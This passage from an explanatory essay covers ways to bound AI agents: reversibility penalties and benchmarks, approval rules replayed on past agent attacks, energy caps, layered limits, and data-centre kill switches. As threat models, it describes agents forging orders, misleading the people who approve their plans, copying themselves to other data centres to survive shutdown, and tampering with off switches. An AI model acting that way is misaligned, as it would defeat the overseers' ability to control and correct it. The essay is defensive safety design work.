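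Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate both as a penalty and as a filter that rejects an action and makes the agent choose again. In one test, an agent could reach its goal by a stone path or by walking on grass, which its steps would ruin. With the filter set at 0.2, the agent never stepped on the grass, even during training, but it learned to reach the goal more slowly. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed against a wall may be permanently stuck, an agent with the penalty solved all 1,000 test levels.

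In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out that the program can mistake an agent's habits for laws of nature, looks only a fixed distance ahead, and uses a single threshold for every situation. It also can't undo a bad action. Their own agent, which builds on the method, records how often it returns to a state within a set number of steps, and goes back one step when an action turns out much worse than expected. This reduced falls in a cliff-walking game by more than 99.8%. But the agent goes back by resetting the simulation, which is impossible after a real fall.

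*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested a safety program that takes control when it predicts the agent is about to become stuck. The agent had to steer past a trap that pulled harder than the agent could push. The table shows how often the agent ended up in the trap.

| Size of trap (0 to 1) | No safety program | Learned safety program | Safety program that knows which states are traps |
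|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 93% | 91% | 0% |

The learned program worked well only for small traps. The program with perfect knowledge always kept the agent out of the trap, but with the two largest traps the agent never reached its goal.

In another test, a cube slid towards the edge of a table, and the robot arm couldn't reach around to stop it. At one difficult setting, the cube fell in 95% of runs whichever safety program was in use. But given one state that led to a fall and one that didn't, the learned program told them apart about 98% of the time. Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that when a robot can't prevent a failure, the program should call a person. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) had already used a learned estimate of reversibility to decide when a robot should ask for help.

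### Undo for software agents

The most recent work concerns agents that send messages and edit files. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which designers can always roll back, from the agent's effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort software actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for the least reversible. An action counts as fully reversible only if the earlier state is on record, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending content to an outsider is always R4, because deleting a message doesn't make the reader forget it. An email to an outsider therefore gets the highest rating, although sending it uses very little energy.

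They replayed records of earlier agents to see when a rule based on these classes would have required a person's approval. They could identify the damaging action in 29 successful attacks. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change to data would have caught 18. The new rule caught the other 11 only because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak information. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But nobody was there to approve or refuse the actions, so the replay doesn't show how much harm the rule would have prevented.

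The ratings also depend on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's register covers 536 software tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and most of the others were higher. Undoing an action can also do damage, because restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later additions.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that blocks an action unless it can find a way to reverse it. Each step towards reversing the action has a score from 0 to 1, and the program blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8. Someone has to set these scores by hand, which requires value judgements. For example, the program allows a booking if the designer decides that a cancellation fee reduces the score by 0.1, but blocks it if the designer sets the reduction at 0.3.

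Kang and colleagues tested six AI models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Blocking improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, but the strongest model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm they avoided.

A penalty on irreversible actions would change the result in the polluting factory example. The filter would no longer score worse than the forged order, because workers can remove a filter but nobody can unsend an order. However, nobody can unsend the honest report either, so it would receive the same penalty as the forgery. A measure of permanence might also penalize Mickey's flood only lightly, because a wet workshop floor dries by itself.

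### Cognitive work

Daniel Murfet's essay *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* focuses on information rather than energy. Murfet uses the term "cognitive work" for changes that steer the world's information in a particular direction and would rarely happen by accident. Just as a power station and a machine together do physical work, such as lifting a load, a data centre and an AI model together do cognitive work whenever they answer a question or help someone make a decision.

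Murfet compares a trained model to a boulder on a hillside, which is only a collection of atoms but can do work because of where it is. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) are only bits, but they are in an arrangement that would almost never arise by chance. Murfet also argues that people can cope with only a limited range of speed and complexity in their surroundings, as with temperature and pressure. Many AI systems working at once might exceed that range even if none of them was badly designed.

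The essay offers a way of talking about AI safety, not a finished measure, and a commenter doubted that it could become one. Physical work is a useful idea because it obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and the commenter asked what laws would play that role for the essay's measure. People can copy an algorithm with almost no effort, and a short password can unlock a very powerful program. Training a model on meaningless labels also takes as much effort as training it on useful ones.

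Murfet replied that the laws are those of information theory, and gave an example. Someone faces a chemistry question with four equally likely answers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A model that rules out two of the answers removes 1 bit. A model trained on meaningless labels removes none, because nothing it has stored is related to the question.

When another commenter asked how to measure cognitive work in general, Murfet had no definite answer. One suggestion was that researchers might infer it from other quantities, as engineers infer the work done on a system from its change in energy and the heat it exchanged, but Murfet did not know which quantities to use. A third commenter suggested that threatening humanity's existence might take much more cognitive work than useful tasks do. Like Fowler's similar conjecture about entropy, this is untested.

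Counting bits measures a message's effect on its reader, which neither an electricity meter nor Fowler's bound on search can do. But it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Picking one missile target from 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits, and so does picking one restaurant from 1,024. A lie can even have a negative score. If a reader is 90% sure of a fact and a false report reduces that to 50%, the reader's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the report has undone about half a bit of cognitive work.

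Murfet says that cognitive work is literally work in the physical sense. If so, a designer could convert it to joules, but the amount would be far too small to meter. By Landauer's limit, the bit in the chemistry example corresponds to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while the median Gemini prompt uses 864 joules.

### Weighting each joule by its consequences

A designer could keep the electricity meter but count some joules more heavily than others:

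I = Σ wᵢEᵢ

Eᵢ is the energy the agent uses for act i, and wᵢ is a weight for what that act could set off. Suppose the cap on I is 260 gigajoules, and an email ordering a general to launch a missile uses 1,020 joules. The cap blocks the email only if its weight is more than about 255 million. An email inviting the same general to lunch should have a weight close to 1. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to read both emails and know how much damage a missile can do to a city.

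If the designer uses energy gain as the weight, I becomes the energy that the agent's acts release. That is still value-neutral, but it leaves out theft and election fraud. To include them, the weight has to reflect harm. If act i does harm Hᵢ, the weight that gives the right answer is

wᵢ = Hᵢ / Eᵢ

and therefore wᵢEᵢ = Hᵢ. The energy cancels out. To find the correct weight, the designer must already know how harmful the act is, and then the meter reading adds nothing.

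Rougher weights can be useful where more energy use generally means more danger. An excavator burns about 14 litres of diesel an hour, or 500 megajoules. With a cap of 100 gigajoules and a weight of 1, it can dig in an empty quarry for 200 hours. If the designer sets a weight of 100 for digging near a gas main, the same cap allows 2 hours. People can agree that a gas main deserves extra care without agreeing on a full theory of value. But the weight only limits how long the excavator can dig near the main, and a single careless scoop can break the pipe.

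### A physical cap as one limit among several

A physical cap doesn't have to prevent every kind of harm if other limits cover what it misses. The table compares several dangers.

| Danger | What a physical cap does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy machine goes out of control | Limits its force and running time | Barriers, since a small machine can still hit someone |
| The agent builds a factory nobody asked for | Stops the work when the energy or materials run out | A spending limit, since the agent could pay a contractor |
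| A device makes copies of itself | Stops the growth if the copies need supplied power or materials | Sealed premises, since copies outside might run on sunlight |
| The agent forges an order | Nothing | A list of permitted recipients, and signatures the agent can't produce |
| The agent steals money or leaks a file | Nothing | No access to the account or the file |
| The agent misleads the person who approves its plans | Nothing | A second person who checks the plan independently |

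The cap is most useful against growth. In the earlier example, a population that began with one 1-watt device doubled every week and reached 131 kilowatts after 17 weeks. If all the devices depend on a 100-kilowatt supply, they can't complete the seventeenth doubling. A limit on materials can stop them much sooner. If each device weighs a kilogram and the agent has 100 kilograms of material, the material runs out during the seventh doubling.

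Construction is similar, as long as the agent has to make things itself. An agent could smelt about 4 tonnes of aluminium with 260 gigajoules, but an agent with a bank account could order 400 tonnes from someone else.

Designers should keep the limits on energy use, messages and permissions separate. A single combined score would let an agent make up for a dangerous message by saving electricity. With separate limits, a plan must satisfy every one.

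The other limits also have weaknesses. An agent allowed to write only to its operator can still mislead the operator, who can write to anyone. Human approval takes time, and people may stop reading the requests carefully. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their rule would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, so a company with 1,000 such runs a day would have to answer about 1,600 requests.

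### Cutting off the electricity

A physical limit can also be a switch that shuts off the computers. *Ulrik Horn's Shortform* argues that electricity regulation is a neglected opportunity for AI safety. Governments already regulate the grid closely, and Horn expects they could require "kill switches" for data centres to protect it, with little public controversy.

A more cautious argument from 2026 is that energy controls, though unreliable, fail for different reasons than other safeguards. An agent might deceive its operators or break into the software that monitors it, but it would still need a building with a power supply. Large data centres are hard to hide or move. An agent that depended on one might have to secure its power supply before it could safely resist its operators, which would give people more time to notice.

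Probability theory supports this argument, with a condition. The chance that two safeguards both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that B fails when A has already failed. Suppose the software safeguards fail 10% of the time and cutting the power fails half the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 5% of the time, so even a poor switch halves the risk. But if an agent that defeats the software always copies itself to other data centres first, P(B | A) is 100% and the switch adds nothing.

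Such a switch might resemble the arrangement in Texas, where a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, makes large electricity users accept disconnection during grid emergencies. COMPASS (2025), in a guide from the University of Texas, puts the default threshold at 75 megawatts. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that an order of 23 July 2026 requires one new data centre to be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes, with a physical circuit breaker if necessary. According to the law firm White & Case, the grid operator must give at least 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

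These rules are meant to protect the grid and would need changes to reliably stop an agent. The law also creates a voluntary scheme in which large users can switch to backup generators when a utility asks, as Utility Dive explains, but this leaves the computers running. Thirty minutes is also too slow for many information actions. The false tweet about the White House, for example, moved share prices within seconds.

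The 75-megawatt threshold is far too high to single out one agent. The attack on the simulated company network needed at most 109 kilowatts, less than a six-hundredth of that. Officials might also hesitate to cut off a whole data centre to stop one agent, because this could shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the switch. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in the safety system meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. A hand-operated breaker isn't vulnerable to malware, but a person still has to decide to use it.

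The argument is sound for a large AI system that runs in a few known buildings and has not copied itself elsewhere. It is much weaker for small models that anyone can download and for harm that takes only seconds.

### A procedure for designers

Suppose a designer wants an agent to fit the 50-gigajoule filter at the polluting factory.

1. **List the possible harms.** Include everything the agent could do with its equipment, accounts and contacts, such as flooding the site or forging an order. Mark the harms that need a lot of energy or material.
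2. **Set the physical cap.** Work out how much the task needs and add a margin, for example a total of 60 gigajoules. Enforce the cap with a fuse, a fuel tank or a metered supply that the agent can't alter, and count the contractors' machines too.
3. **Remove access that the task doesn't need.** The agent needs the factory's drawings and a budget for parts. It doesn't need the regulator's letterhead or the factory's payroll.
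4. **Restrict its messages.** Let the agent write to the parts supplier and the site manager. If it wants to report the factory to the regulator, a person should read the report and send it.
5. **Test what people can undo.** Try each undo before relying on it, including after someone else has made changes. Require human approval for anything irreversible, and show the approver the exact command as well as the agent's description of it.
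6. **Check the off switch.** Cut the power by hand, make sure that backup generators don't restart the agent, and find out what else stops working.
7. **Look for gaps.** Ask people who did not design the limits to cause each harm on the list, in a simulation, without breaking any of them. If they succeed, add or tighten a limit and try again.
8. **Repeat the tests after every change.** A new model, a faster chip or an extra permission can make a harmful plan possible under the old limits.
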